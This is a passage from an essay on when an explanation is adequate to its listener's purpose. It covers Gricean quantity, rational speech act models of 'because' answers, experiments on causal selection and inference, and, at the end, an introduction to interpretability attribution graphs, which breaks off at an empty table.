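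"She hasn't been to a salon" would settle the matter. Ruth could also work out the whole story from it, since the only possibility left would be that Victoria went to the islands and it was sunny. Yet this answer has goodness 0, because staying away from salons does not cause a tan. Lewis would count it as information about the causal history, and it is more useful to the doctor than the complete explanation because of what she wants to use the answer for.

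## How the listener's purpose sets the amount that is enough

The reply about the Canary Islands was enough for Ruth but not for Victoria's doctor, who wanted the answer for a different purpose. How much an explainer should say depends on what the listener will do with the answer.

The philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, proposed that people in a conversation normally try to contribute what its accepted purpose requires. His *maxim of quantity* is to give as much information as the current purposes of the exchange require, and no more. He compared this to helping someone mend a car. If the person needs four screws, the helper should hand over four, not two or six.

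Grice had doubts about the second half, since saying too much might only waste time. But extra information can also raise side issues, and a listener may look for a point in it that isn't there. Grice suspected that a separate maxim, "Be relevant", already covered these cases, though he found relevance very hard to analyse. He also admitted that he had written the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information, when they also talk to influence what others do.

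The maxim ties the length of an explanation to its purpose, but it doesn't include a method for working out how much a listener needs. Harding and colleagues' account provides one. It belongs to the rational speech act framework, a family of models that turn Grice's ideas into calculations about speakers and listeners who reason about each other. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) had already added the listener's actions to such a model. Harding and colleagues apply the idea to answers that begin with "because".

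### A listener with a decision to make

In one of their examples, adapted from Faye, a thatched house catches fire during a drought and a neighbour asks why. He knows that the roof was thatched and that it hadn't rained, but not whether either of these things causes fires. He thinks there are four equally likely possibilities:

- Only thatch matters.
- Only drought matters.
- A fire needs both.
- Either is enough.

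The neighbour's own roof is thatched, and he is wondering whether to replace it. He assumes that whatever causes fires next door would also cause them at his house. The model gives each action a reward in each possible situation. Replacing the roof always has a reward of 0. Keeping it has a reward of 1 if only drought matters, because he saves the expense, and −1 in the other three cases. In fact the fire needed both thatch and drought, so he should replace the roof.

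The simplest listener in the model, the *literal listener*, takes an answer at face value. He rules out every situation in which the answer would be false and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. Then he chooses an action. If m is the message he has heard, the probability that he chooses action a is

π₀(a | m) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of a, given m).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is a *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 he chooses at random, and as β grows he comes closer to always choosing the action with the highest expected reward.

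If the neighbour hears nothing, the expected reward of keeping the thatch is (−1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.5. With β = 1, the chance that he replaces it is 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or about 0.62. We can work out the effect of each answer in the same way:

| What he hears | Possibilities left | Expected reward of keeping the thatch | Chance that he replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | −0.50 | 0.62 |
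| "Because of the thatch" | Only thatch, both needed, either enough | −1.00 | 0.73 |
| "Because of the drought" | Only drought, both needed, either enough | −0.33 | 0.58 |

Harding and colleagues use the example to show that two answers can be equally informative without being equally useful. Each answer rules out one false possibility and raises the probability of the true one from 1/4 to 1/3. But the answer about the drought rules out the possibility that only thatch matters, and that possibility was a reason to replace the roof. So the neighbour learns something true about the cause of the fire but becomes less likely to make the right choice than if he had heard nothing.

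This happens only because he chooses imperfectly. Keeping the thatch has a negative expected reward in all three rows, so a perfect maximiser would replace the roof whatever he heard, and neither answer would help or harm him. Harding and colleagues usually assume perfect maximisers, but here the difference they describe requires a finite β.

### A speaker who weighs usefulness against cost

The speaker in the model knows what the situation s really is and wants the listener to do well. She works out how he would act on each message and what reward he would get:

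U(m, s) = Σ π₀(a | m) × R(a, s).

The sum runs over his possible actions, and R(a, s) is the reward of action a in situation s. With β = 1, U is −0.27 for the answer about the thatch and −0.42 for the answer about the drought. She then subtracts the cost of the message and tends to choose whichever leaves the most:

P_S(m | s) ∝ exp(β_S × [U(m, s) − Cost(m)]).

Here β_S measures how reliably she chooses the best message.

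She could also say that the fire needed both thatch and drought. That would tell the neighbour exactly which possibility is true, but U would still be −0.27, because his decision depends only on whether thatch was a cause. If the longer answer takes any extra time or effort, she should give the shorter one.

An explanation takes effort from the listener as well as the speaker, so the shortest wording does not always take the least effort overall. Suppose a short circuit caused a fire and was also the most noteworthy event of the year. "The short circuit caused it" is normally easier to understand than "the most noteworthy event of the year caused it". But a listener who knows all about the event and has never heard the term "short circuit" would find the longer description easier.

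### A listener who reasons about the speaker

The third figure in the model, the *pragmatic listener*, asks why the speaker chose this message rather than another. He gives more weight to situations in which she would have been likely to say it:

P_L(s | m) ∝ Prior(s) × P_S(m | s).

Prior(s) is the probability he gave the situation before he heard the message. Harding and colleagues define the goodness of an explanation as the amount by which it raises this listener's expected reward:

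Goodness(m, s) = Σ π_L(a | m) × R(a, s) − Σ π_Prior(a) × R(a, s).

The first sum is the reward the listener can expect in the actual situation after hearing m, and the second is what he could have expected if he had heard nothing. A negative result means the speaker would have done better to keep quiet. Halpern and Pearl's "goodness" is a different quantity, the probability that a cited fact was a sufficient cause.

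A badly chosen answer can do more harm when the listener reasons about why the speaker chose it. Suppose the neighbour believes she would always pick the more useful of the two short answers, and so would mention the drought only if nothing else mattered. When he hears "because of the drought", he concludes that thatch is safe, and with β = 1 the chance that he replaces his roof falls to 0.27.

The same reasoning allows a speaker to inform someone by telling him what he already knows. In Harding and colleagues' example, Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows his lateness is one cause, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday the week before and wonders whether that is another. He asks Alice why Charlie is cross, and she has time to mention only one cause. Bob will apologise for being late in any case, but he would rather not bring up the birthday unless it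 matters. The right apology has a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1.

If Alice answers "because you were late", a literal listener learns nothing. But Bob can infer that the birthday was not a cause, because Alice would have mentioned it if it were, since that is what he needs to know. If he began by thinking the birthday was equally likely to be a cause or not, and he always chooses the best action, her answer raises his expected reward from 0 to 1. The example is meant as a counterexample to Halpern and Pearl's condition EX4, since Bob already knew that he was late.

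Grice described a similar inference. A tutor writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job, and says only that his English is excellent and that he attends tutorials regularly. The reader knows that the tutor could have said more and must have realised that more was wanted, so she concludes that the student is no good at philosophy.

### When the shorter answer fails

Such inferences make it risky to leave out a cause the listener needs. Harding and colleagues imagine that Bob comes home to find some of his milk gone. He knows that Charlie, Dana or both drank it, and wants to confront whoever did. He asks a fourth housemate, Alice, who knows that they both did.

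Confronting the only culprit has a reward of 1, and confronting the wrong person has a reward of −1. If both are guilty, confronting both has a reward of 1 and confronting just one has a reward of 0. It is also 0 if he confronts both when only one is guilty. If Bob thinks the three possibilities equally likely, we can compare Alice's answers for β = 1:

| What Bob hears | How he interprets it | Chance that he confronts both |
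|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0.41 |
| "Charlie drank it" | Literally | 0.42 |
| "Charlie drank it" | As the most useful thing Alice could have said | 0.24 |
| "Charlie and Dana both drank it" | Literally | 0.58 |

Taken literally, the short answer, "Charlie drank it", is almost useless to him. If he thinks Alice would have mentioned Dana if Dana were guilty, the answer is worse than silence. Even if he took it literally and always chose the action with the highest expected reward, it could still leave him worse off. With no information, he would confront both Charlie and Dana. After hearing the answer, he would expect to do just as well by confronting Charlie alone, so he might let Dana off.

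If Charlie and Dana both took Bob's food and Alice names only Charlie, how much Bob misses depends on what he already believes. If he knows that Dana usually takes his food and Charlie rarely does, he will assume that Dana took some anyway, so he misses little. What Bob can infer from a short answer also depends on how hard it would have been for Alice to give a longer one. If he knows that she had no time to name two people, he can't conclude from her silence about Dana that Dana is innocent.

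Describing a cause too specifically can mislead. Suppose a pigeon pecks at any red target, and someone who wants to buy more targets asks why it pecked at a scarlet one. "Because it's scarlet" is true, but he may conclude that the pigeon ignores crimson and buy only scarlet targets. "Because it's red" is less specific but gives him a better idea of what to buy.

### When the explainer doesn't know the purpose

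Explainers often don't know exactly what a listener has to decide. Harding and colleagues first consider a speaker who can list the possible decision problems. She weights the reward in each problem by how likely that problem is, then adds up the results.

Suppose the neighbour may be thinking about his roof or wondering whether to move to an area without droughts. He would rather stay where he is unless drought causes fires. If the speaker thinks the two decisions are equally likely, mentioning the thatch and mentioning the drought are equally useful. Mentioning both is now also worthwhile, because with β = 1, adding the drought to an answer about the thatch raises the chance that he makes the right decision about moving from 0.58 to 0.73. The addition would not have helped him if he were thinking only about the roof. But if he already knows that drought was a cause, the speaker should mention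 the thatch, because hearing about the drought again would not help him with either decision.

A causal answer can also be useful where advice would not. Suppose the neighbour wants his house to burn down so that he can collect the insurance money. "Replace your roof" would then be the wrong advice, but knowing that thatch was a cause would still help him. Sumers and colleagues make a similar point about a friend about to step into a busy street. "Cross after that car passes!" tells him what to do, while "Look both ways!" lets him check for cars that the speaker can't see and is also useful at the next street.

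If the speaker can't list the possible decisions, Harding and colleagues suggest that she imagine the listener playing a *manipulation game*. He picks one variable to change, and we consider all the ways the background conditions might have been. He scores a point for each case in which changing his variable would change whether the event happens, weighted by the probability of that case. In the simplest form, the reward for picking variable X in model M is

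R(X, M) = Σ P(u′) × Manipulates(X, event | M, u′).

The sum is over all contexts u′, and Manipulates is 1 if some change to X would change the outcome in that context and 0 otherwise. The game represents a general interest in controlling events of this kind, and it favours causes that make a difference under many conditions.

To apply it to the fire, suppose that 20 per cent of roofs are thatched and that there is a drought 70 per cent of the time. The rewards are then as follows:

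| Variable he changes | Only thatch matters | Only drought matters | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Drought | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If a fire needs both thatch and drought, changing the roof makes a difference only during a drought, which is 70 per cent of the time, and changing the weather makes a difference only to the 20 per cent of houses with thatch. The speaker should therefore mention the thatch, the rarer cause. If either thatch or drought is enough to cause a fire, she should mention the drought, the more common cause. Harding and colleagues cite experiments in which people show the same pattern.

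In this form of the game, the reward depends on how the causes work but not on which of them were present on a particular occasion. Ruth already knows how people get tans, so nothing she could learn about Victoria's trip would improve her score. The goodness of "she was in the Canaries" would therefore be 0 for her, which is odd because Harding and colleagues introduce their theory with a version of this example. They mention a variant of the reward that does depend on what actually happened, and a question like Ruth's seems to need something similar.

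### A rule for when to stop

Harding and colleagues' model allows an explainer to compare answers, but they do not say when she has said enough. We can infer a rule from the model, although they do not propose it themselves:

*An explanation is enough for a listener when no further true addition, whether one fact or several together, would help him by more than it costs.*

Let V(m) be the reward the listener can expect in the actual situation after hearing m. Then m is enough if, for every true addition x,

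V(m and x) − V(m) ≤ Cost(x).

"Because of the thatch" is enough for the neighbour who is thinking only about his roof, since adding the drought would not raise his expected reward. Adding the thatch to "because of the drought" would raise it by about 0.15, so the drought alone is not enough. If Bob is a literal listener, adding Dana's name to Charlie's would also raise his expected reward by about 0.15. Alice should therefore mention Dana unless the combined burden on her and Bob would be greater than 0.15.

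The rule gives a more definite meaning to the words "as fully as the audience's purpose requires" in the working definition of adequacy. The boundary is still not sharp, because nobody can measure rewards and costs this exactly outside an invented example. The rule also doesn't show that everything already in the explanation was necessary, since an explainer may be right to stop even after saying more than the audience needed.

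### Facts that help only together

An explainer who applies the rule to one addition at a time can go badly wrong. Suppose a house burned down because of faulty wiring and a faulty heater, either of which would have been enough. A woman next door has the same faults in her house and will lose it unless she repairs both. A fire would cost her 10, and each repair costs 2. She thinks the wiring and the heater each have only a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, so at present she would repair neither and lose 10.

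If she hears only about the wiring, she will repair it and the heater will still burn the house down, so she loses 12. The same happens if she hears only about the heater. If she hears about both, she repairs both and loses only 4. Compared with hearing neither fact, hearing just one leaves her worse off by 2, while hearing both leaves her better off by 6.

The rule gives the right result here because it covers facts added in combination. But checking every combination is seldom practical, since 20 facts can be combined in more than a million ways. An explainer can reduce the work by looking at how the causes are related. For example, if she mentions a cause that was enough by itself to produce the effect, she should check whether another cause was also enough.

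### Listeners with mistaken beliefs

The rule compares what the listener would do, given his own beliefs, with what would be best in the actual situation. An explainer who follows it can therefore allow for his mistakes, but only if she knows about them. Suppose the neighbour always chooses the action with the highest expected reward, and wrongly believes there is a 70 per cent chance that only drought matters and a 10 per cent chance of each of the other three possibilities. The expected reward of keeping his thatch is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and he will keep it unless someone tells him that thatch was a cause. An explainer who assumed that he thought all four possibilities equally likely would expect him to replace the roof anyway and might say nothing.

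The model works less well for a listener who is certain of something false. If the neighbour has ruled out thatch as a cause of fires, "because of the thatch" is false in every situation he considers possible, and the formula doesn't determine what he should believe next. The model also assumes that he has already thought of every relevant variable. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that explanations are often most useful when they introduce a factor the listener had never considered.

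A listener may also disbelieve everything the explainer tells him. No addition would help him, so by the rule the explanation is enough, even if he is about to make a serious mistake. The explainer may as well stop talking, but her explanation is hardly adequate. We should therefore treat the rule as a test of adequacy only for listeners who can understand and believe the additions.

### Explainers who guess the purpose or hide a cause

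Grice wrote that "Information, like money, is often given without the giver's knowing" how the recipient will use it. He thought a speaker should normally include a detail if it would let the hearer answer many different further questions. Applying the stopping rule to a weighted list of decisions has a similar effect, because the more decisions the listener might face, the more likely it is that some further detail will be worth including.

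But an explainer who leaves the listener's real purpose off the list can satisfy the rule and still omit what the listener needs. A friend of Victoria's might do this if she assumed that the doctor was just making conversation. Asking what the information is for would often take less effort than adding enough detail for every possible purpose.

Harding and colleagues also assume that the speaker is perfectly cooperative and knows everything relevant, but neither is always true. Grice distinguished a speaker who openly declines to say more, for example by saying that her lips are sealed, from one who quietly breaks a maxim and so is more likely to mislead.

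Suppose Charlie is cross about the birthday as well, but Alice wants Bob to get the apology wrong. She can say "because you were late", which is true, and leave him to infer that the birthday doesn't matter. How much he should read into her silence depends on how likely she is to leave the birthday out when it does matter. If he puts that chance at h, and began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely, the probability that only his lateness matters is

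1/(1 + h).

If he trusts her completely, h is 0 and he can be certain. If h is 0.25, the probability is 0.8. If she would never mention the birthday, h is 1 and her answer leaves his probability at 0.5, where it started. h would also be higher if Alice were honest but might not know about the birthday.

The stopping rule is still the right standard for an uncooperative speaker's answer, since Bob hasn't heard enough if a true addition to her answer would make him change his apology. But he can't apply the rule himself, because he doesn't know what she has left out. He needs an independent reason to trust her or another way to learn about the causes she hasn't mentioned.

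### Usefulness and understanding

A critic may object that the rule measures how well an explanation helps the listener act, when it should measure how well it helps him understand. The neighbour who always chooses the best action would have replaced his roof without being told anything. By the rule, saying nothing was enough for him, yet he still doesn't know why the house caught fire.

Simulations by Sumers and colleagues show how much telling the truth can differ from being useful to the listener. In their game, a listener picks one of three objects, each worth the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. A speaker who knows these values can send one message about a colour or shape. When she tried only to give the listener accurate beliefs, she always told the truth, and he picked the best object 50 per cent of the time. When she tried to maximise his reward, she told the truth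 only 36 per cent of the time and often exaggerated a value, but he picked the best object 74 per cent of the time.

The stopping rule excludes these false messages because it applies only to true additions. Harding and colleagues' formula for the speaker includes only usefulness and cost, so a useful falsehood could score well in their model, even though they define a "because" answer as a claim about a real cause.

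Usefulness and accuracy may diverge mainly when the listener's purpose is narrow. In Sumers and colleagues' game, exaggerated messages earned the listener an average reward of 1.28 when he was choosing among the three objects in front of him, compared with 0.54 for truthful messages. Across all possible sets of three objects, the same exaggerated messages did slightly worse than truthful ones, at 0.52 compared with 0.54. The speaker became more truthful when she had to consider a wider range of choices.

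Harding and colleagues similarly emphasise that a decision problem can be very abstract. In their view, a scientist seeking an explanation on her own is trying to become able to answer a why-question from a hypothetical listener with similar goals. They concede in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, a shorter version of their paper, that more philosophical work is needed on questions that will never lead to a concrete decision. Another option is to value accurate beliefs for their own sake. Sumers, Ho and colleagues do this in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, where the speaker cares about both what the listener believes and how he acts.

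The objection does show that the rule can't be applied to a curious listener until someone has said what he wants to understand. If he wants to be able to answer every question about how the fire might have gone differently, almost any true detail about its causes will help, and the explainer's only reason to stop will be the time and effort of adding more. If he wants to know whether the house would have burned in a wet year, "it needed both the thatch and the drought" is enough, but "because of the thatch" is not.

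## How people judge and interpret incomplete explanations

The stopping rule is a standard for what explainers should say. Psychologists have tested what explainers actually say and what listeners conclude from it. *Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2022) traces this approach partly to Hilton (1990), who pointed out that explaining involves a listener: "Someone explains something to someone."

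### Whether explainers allow for what the listener knows

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, recruited 100 people online and analysed the answers of 95. On a map of a small town, Alice is taking her friend Bob to a convenience store for a snack. She would normally go straight to the nearest one, but four things may affect her route. A parade may have closed Main Street, she may need to stop for cash, one of the two stores may be shut, and the bank workers may be on strike. At some point Bob asks why they are going this way. Participants knew which of the four conditions held, and ticked the statements they thought Alice should make in reply, from none to all four.

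Participants were selective about which true facts to include in an explanation. When Alice took a detour because she needed cash, most had her say only that, and almost none had her add that Main Street was open, although it was. In another scenario, Bob said nothing when Alice first walked east, then asked why when she turned south. Participants preferred to tell him that she didn't need cash rather than that the western store was closed. Chandra and colleagues think his earlier silence suggested that he already knew the store was closed. Participants also anticipated later confusion. In one case they had Alice mention the parade, which was unrelated to Bob's question but would have puzzled him later in the walk.

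In Chandra and colleagues' model, Alice tries to make her route less surprising to Bob, both now and later. Each statement carries a penalty, with an extra "social cost" for telling him something he already knows. The researchers compared this model with versions that each lacked one part. In the table, r² is the share of the variation in participants' choices that each version accounts for.

| Version of the model | r² |
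|---|---|
| Full model | 0.88 |
| Alice assumes that Bob expects nothing unusual | 0.86 |
| Alice ignores Bob's later confusion | 0.81 |
| No social cost, but Alice considers how Bob will interpret her choice of words | 0.73 |
| No social cost | 0.51 |

The social cost makes the biggest difference, so people seem to avoid telling listeners what they already know. This supports Halpern and Pearl's condition EX4 as a description of what people prefer, though not as a strict rule. The evidence that explainers adapt to a particular listener is much weaker. The model does almost as well if Alice ignores everything Bob has seen and treats him as someone who expects an ordinary walk. Participants could therefore have made most of their choices by leaving out what any newcomer would take for granted.

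### Which cause people cite

An explanation often has room for only one cause. For decades, many writers on causation, including the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, held that people prefer to cite the abnormal one. Later experiments found that this preference depends on how the causes combine.

Gerstenberg and Icard showed people video clips in which balls A and B roll towards a third ball, E. Each must first get past a blocker. One blocker lets a ball through 80 per cent of the time, the other 20 per cent. In one version, both balls must hit E to send it through a gate, while in the other a single hit is enough. Participants watched ten clips, then one in which both balls got past the blockers and E went through the gate. They had to say whether E went through because A got past its blocker or because B did. They tended to cite the ball less likely to get past its blocker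 when E needed both hits, and the more likely one when a single hit was enough.

Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg replicated this in two experiments. Some participants saw the balls, and others saw a story in which Suzy and Billy share an office with a motion detector. Their boss has told one of them to stay away that morning, but both come in and the detector goes off. The abnormal cause is the arrival of the person who broke the rule.

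| Experiment | Participants analysed | Cited the abnormal cause when the outcome needed both | Cited the abnormal cause when either was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 89% | 32% |
| 2 | 143 | 87% | 33% |

These averages don't show how participants differed. In the second experiment, each participant explained both kinds of case. Eighty switched from the abnormal cause to the normal one, as the theory predicts, but 44 cited the abnormal cause both times, 16 cited the normal cause both times, and three switched in the opposite direction.

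Psychologists disagree about why this pattern occurs. One theory is that people cite the cause they want to blame, but it's odd to blame a ball, and the theory doesn't explain why people cite the employee who obeyed the boss when either arrival would have set off the detector on its own. Another theory is that abnormal events make us think about how things would normally have gone, which makes it easier to notice that the outcome depended on those events.

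A third theory is that people cite the cause that would be most useful to change. Harding and colleagues build this idea into their manipulation game, which reproduces the pattern, as the thatch and drought example showed. But their 2025 conference paper includes no new experiment.

In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues (2024) tested the third theory directly with 590 people. In an imaginary game show, a blue switch comes on 80 per cent of the time and an orange switch 20 per cent. Both have just come on, and the participant's team has won or lost a point as a result. A teammate doesn't know these chances but can alter one switch before the next round. She asks why the team won or lost the point. The participant can cite the blue switch, cite the orange switch or say that both explanations are equally good.

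The table gives the switch that would be most useful for the teammate to alter, based on the researchers' calculations.

| What the teammate can do | If the point depends on both switches | If either switch is enough |
|---|---|---|
| To win a point, turn one switch on | Orange | No difference |
| To win a point, raise one switch's chance by 20 percentage points | Orange | Blue |
| To win a point, set one switch's chance to 90% | Orange | Orange |
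| To avoid losing a point, turn one switch off | No difference | Blue |
| To avoid losing a point, lower one switch's chance by 20 percentage points | Orange | Blue |
| To avoid losing a point, set one switch's chance to 10% | Blue | Blue |

If people followed the usual pattern, they would always cite orange when the point depended on both switches and blue when either was enough. In two of the twelve cases, the other switch is more useful. For example, when either switch can win the point and the teammate can set one to 90 per cent, she should pick orange, because blue is already at 80 per cent.

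Predictions based only on usefulness had a correlation of 0.61 with participants' choices of explanation, compared with 0.47 for predictions based only on accuracy, which favour saying that both explanations are equally good. Kirfel, Harding and colleagues conclude that people like to cite the cause that their listener would do best to change. But a correlation of 0.61 leaves a lot unexplained, and participants had just chosen a switch to alter for themselves, which may have made them think more about usefulness than they would in an ordinary conversation.

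### What listeners infer from the choice of cause

If explainers follow a pattern in which causes they mention, listeners can use it to infer things the explainer hasn't said. Suppose your flatmate had to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. You remember that she was good at one and bad at the other, but not which. She tells you, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!" You would probably guess that anatomy was her weak subject.

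Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg tested such guesses in the same two experiments. Participants learned that someone called Ben had seen both balls get through, or both employees come in, and had explained the outcome by citing one of them. In the first experiment, participants knew whether the outcome needed both causes and judged whether the one Ben cited was abnormal. On a scale from 0 (definitely normal) to 100 (definitely abnormal), their ratings averaged 85 when the outcome needed both causes and 41 when either was enough.

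In the second experiment, participants knew which cause was abnormal and had to work out whether the outcome needed both. On a scale where 100 meant that it definitely did, they averaged 74 when Ben cited the abnormal cause and 27 when he cited the normal one. We can compare these answers with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Participants cited the abnormal cause 87 per cent of the time when the outcome needed both and 33 per cent of the time when either was enough. If the two structures were equally likely to begin with, the probability that the outcome needed both, given that Ben cited the abnormal cause, is

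0.87/(0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725.

This is very close to the participants' average of 74. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg report a corresponding figure of 0.275 for a normal cause, which would match the other average just as well, but the same formula gives 0.13/(0.13 + 0.67), or about 0.16. Participants therefore drew the right kind of conclusion when Ben cited the normal cause, but were more cautious than they needed to be.

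An explainer should not rely too much on these inferences. When either cause was enough, about four in ten listeners in the first experiment leaned towards thinking Ben had cited the abnormal one, the opposite of what the pattern suggests. Listeners also seem to draw on how they would explain things themselves. In the second experiment, the choice of cause had about twice as much effect on people who switched causes in their own explanations as on those who always cited the same kind. This makes sense, because someone who would cite the abnormal cause in either case has less reason to infer anything from Ben citing it.

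A listener who knows neither how the causes combine nor which one is abnormal can infer less, but the explanation may still be adequate if he wants to control the outcome. If Ben cites ball A, then probably either E needed both hits and A was unlikely to get through, or one hit was enough and A was likely to get through. In both cases A is the better ball to change, so the listener can choose it without knowing how the causes combine.

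*Functional rule inference from causal selection explanations* (2024) tested whether learning which event someone would pick out as the cause helps people infer the rule behind an outcome. Participants saw the results of random draws from urns and tried to work out the hidden rule that determined each outcome. Some also learned which draw a person would pick out as the cause. Their guesses were significantly closer to the rule than those of participants who saw only the draws, or who received other information about which draws were causally relevant. Singling out one cause can thus help a listener more than other true statements about the causes.

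### Feeling informed and being informed

Short explanations serve people well only if people notice when one is too short. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People rated their understanding lower after writing out, step by step, how each device works. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was much weaker for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for procedures.

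People in these studies overrated explanations they thought they already had, which isn't quite the same as accepting a thin explanation from someone else. But a listener who accepts "the float closes the valve" may also overestimate how well he understands a toilet, and he may not notice until he tries to repair one.

People sometimes prefer explanations that cite more causes. Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues found this preference in 2017 when they had people rate everyday explanations, and suggested that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. In *Not So Simple!* (2023), they found that describing the mechanisms behind the causes strengthens the preference for complex explanations. By contrast, Tania Lombrozo had found in 2007 that people needed disproportionate evidence before they would attribute a patient's symptoms to two diseases when one could explain them all.

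These findings don't necessarily conflict. Lombrozo's participants had to decide what was wrong with the patient, whereas someone who already knows the causes has to decide how many to mention. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) point out in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* that people can judge an explanation by how probable it is or by qualities such as simplicity. But a simple and probable explanation can still leave out what the listener needs.

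Preferring explanations with more causes doesn't reliably protect people from thin explanations either, because an explainer can add causes that are no use to the listener. Sometimes people don't even require a cause. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg mention work by Babak Hemmatian and Steven Sloman in which mere labels serve as explanations, much like the doctor's "dormitive virtue".

One objection to judging an explanation by how well it suits its listener is that this seems to reward whatever makes the listener feel satisfied. A confident expert with a pleasing story would then do better than an honest one who leaves the listener with doubts.

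The objection fails because the working definition of adequacy depends on the listener's purpose, not on satisfaction. We can test whether an explanation has served that purpose by checking what the listener can then correctly infer or do. For example, we could ask Victoria's doctor how likely it is that Victoria has used a tanning salon, and compare the answer with the truth. If the doctor is confident and wrong, the explanation has failed, however much she liked it. The same test rules out explanations that only make an event less surprising, as hearing about the birth control pills did for Salmon's listener.

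Whether a partial explanation appears to be enough for a listener depends on how we test him. He may pass if we ask only about the one cause he has heard of, but fail if we ask what would have happened without it. The test therefore has to cover the decisions or questions for which he wanted the explanation.

### Whether explanations that seem helpful do help

Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, compared how helpful explanations seemed with how much they helped. They studied explanations of how to do something, not why something happened. Fifty people saw maps of a maze-like dungeon and wrote messages to guide a partner to hidden treasure. The partner could see only the area around him. The fifty writers produced 1,200 messages across 24 maps.

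A computer model then scored each message by simulating a traveller who tried to follow it. For every map, the researchers picked a good, a medium and a bad message. One low-scoring message was "Proceed as best you can to the top right of the map." A better one used landmarks, such as a wooden box, to mark each turn.

Another 50 people looked at the maps and rated the messages. On average, their ratings rose by about 18 points out of 100 with each higher level of message quality. Fifty more people searched for the treasure without a message, and 150 searched with one. Those with a message took about eight fewer steps on average, and each higher level of quality reduced that number by nearly four more. People's ratings therefore broadly matched how much the messages helped in the search.

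However, the people who rated the messages had the maps, so they could check whether a direction led to the treasure. A searcher who gets a vague or mistaken message has nothing to compare it with. The experiment gives us some reason to trust informed observers' judgement, but we can't tell from it whether listeners can recognise that the explanation they were given is inadequate.

Explainers seemed to know where more detail would help. Their messages were longer for maps with many corridors and dead ends, where a wrong turn is hard to correct, but not for maps where the treasure was further away. This fits the stopping rule, since an extra instruction is more useful when it prevents such a mistake.

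People's ratings of messages did not always match how well the messages worked for the simulated traveller, which used a large language model to interpret them. People gave high ratings to fifteen messages that the traveller could not follow reliably. These averaged 35 words and often gave exact numbers of steps. Another 19 messages, which averaged 17 words, worked well for the traveller but got lower ratings. A message's rating from one audience may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works for another.

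### How far the results apply to experts

Most of these experiments tested members of the public online, and none compared lay people with experts. The situations were also very simple, with just two possible causes in the causal selection studies. An engineer investigating a real failure may have dozens of possible causes and no agreed account of how they combine. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg also excluded 27 per cent of participants from one experiment and 33 per cent from the other, mainly for failing comprehension checks.

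The preference for leaving out what the listener already knows probably carries over to experts, since they have gaps in their knowledge too. Chandra and colleagues mention that in the programming language JavaScript, adding two empty lists produces an empty piece of text, which surprises even expert programmers. They designed a tool that guesses which misconception led to a programmer's question and corrects it. An expert who already understands most of the language needs only that correction, but a beginner might need more help to understand it.

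It is risky to assume that experts will draw the same conclusions as laypeople from a speaker's choice of cause, because these inferences work only if the speaker and listener agree about what is normal. Suppose a fire investigator tells a homeowner that a loose connection caused a house fire. The homeowner may think loose connections are rare and conclude that the fire also needed something else. If the investigator sees them every week, she may have cited this one because it was common and enough by itself. Another investigator would probably understand her, but she should tell the homeowner that the loose connection could have started the fire on its own.

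## Interpretability findings as partial causal explanations

Someone explaining an AI model's behaviour also has to pick a few causes from many, and her listener may not have heard of any of them. A language model is a neural network that converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of calculation and predicts what text comes next. The rules it follows come from an automatic training process that adjusted its settings to improve its predictions, not from a programmer, so even its developers usually don't know how it arrives at an answer. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to find out which internal calculations cause which behaviour.

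An *activation* is a number that the network calculates while processing a text. A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that researchers can often match to a concept, such as Texas. A *circuit* is a set of components, and the connections between them, that produces most of a particular behaviour. *Steering* is an intervention, in the sense used earlier, that strengthens or weakens a feature while the model runs.

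An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the features that were active on one prompt and of how strongly each affected the others and the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, makes these graphs:

1. Researchers train a *replacement model*, which imitates part of the original network using features that are easier to interpret.
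2. They run the prompt and record which features are active. They hold fixed the *attention patterns*, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word.
3. Wherever the replacement's numbers differ from the original's, they add an *error node* to make up the difference.
4. They calculate the strength of each arrow by multiplying the activation of the feature it starts from by the weight of the connection.
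5. They remove the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph accounts for.

The result may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram.

### Why Claude answered "Austin"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". That output is the explanandum. The model might have reached it in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or memorised it from a similar sentence in its training data, and the answer would be the same either way.

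In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. Together, the Texas and capital features activated features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model reasons in two steps. They also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut as well.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, they checked it by intervening on Claude itself:

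| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
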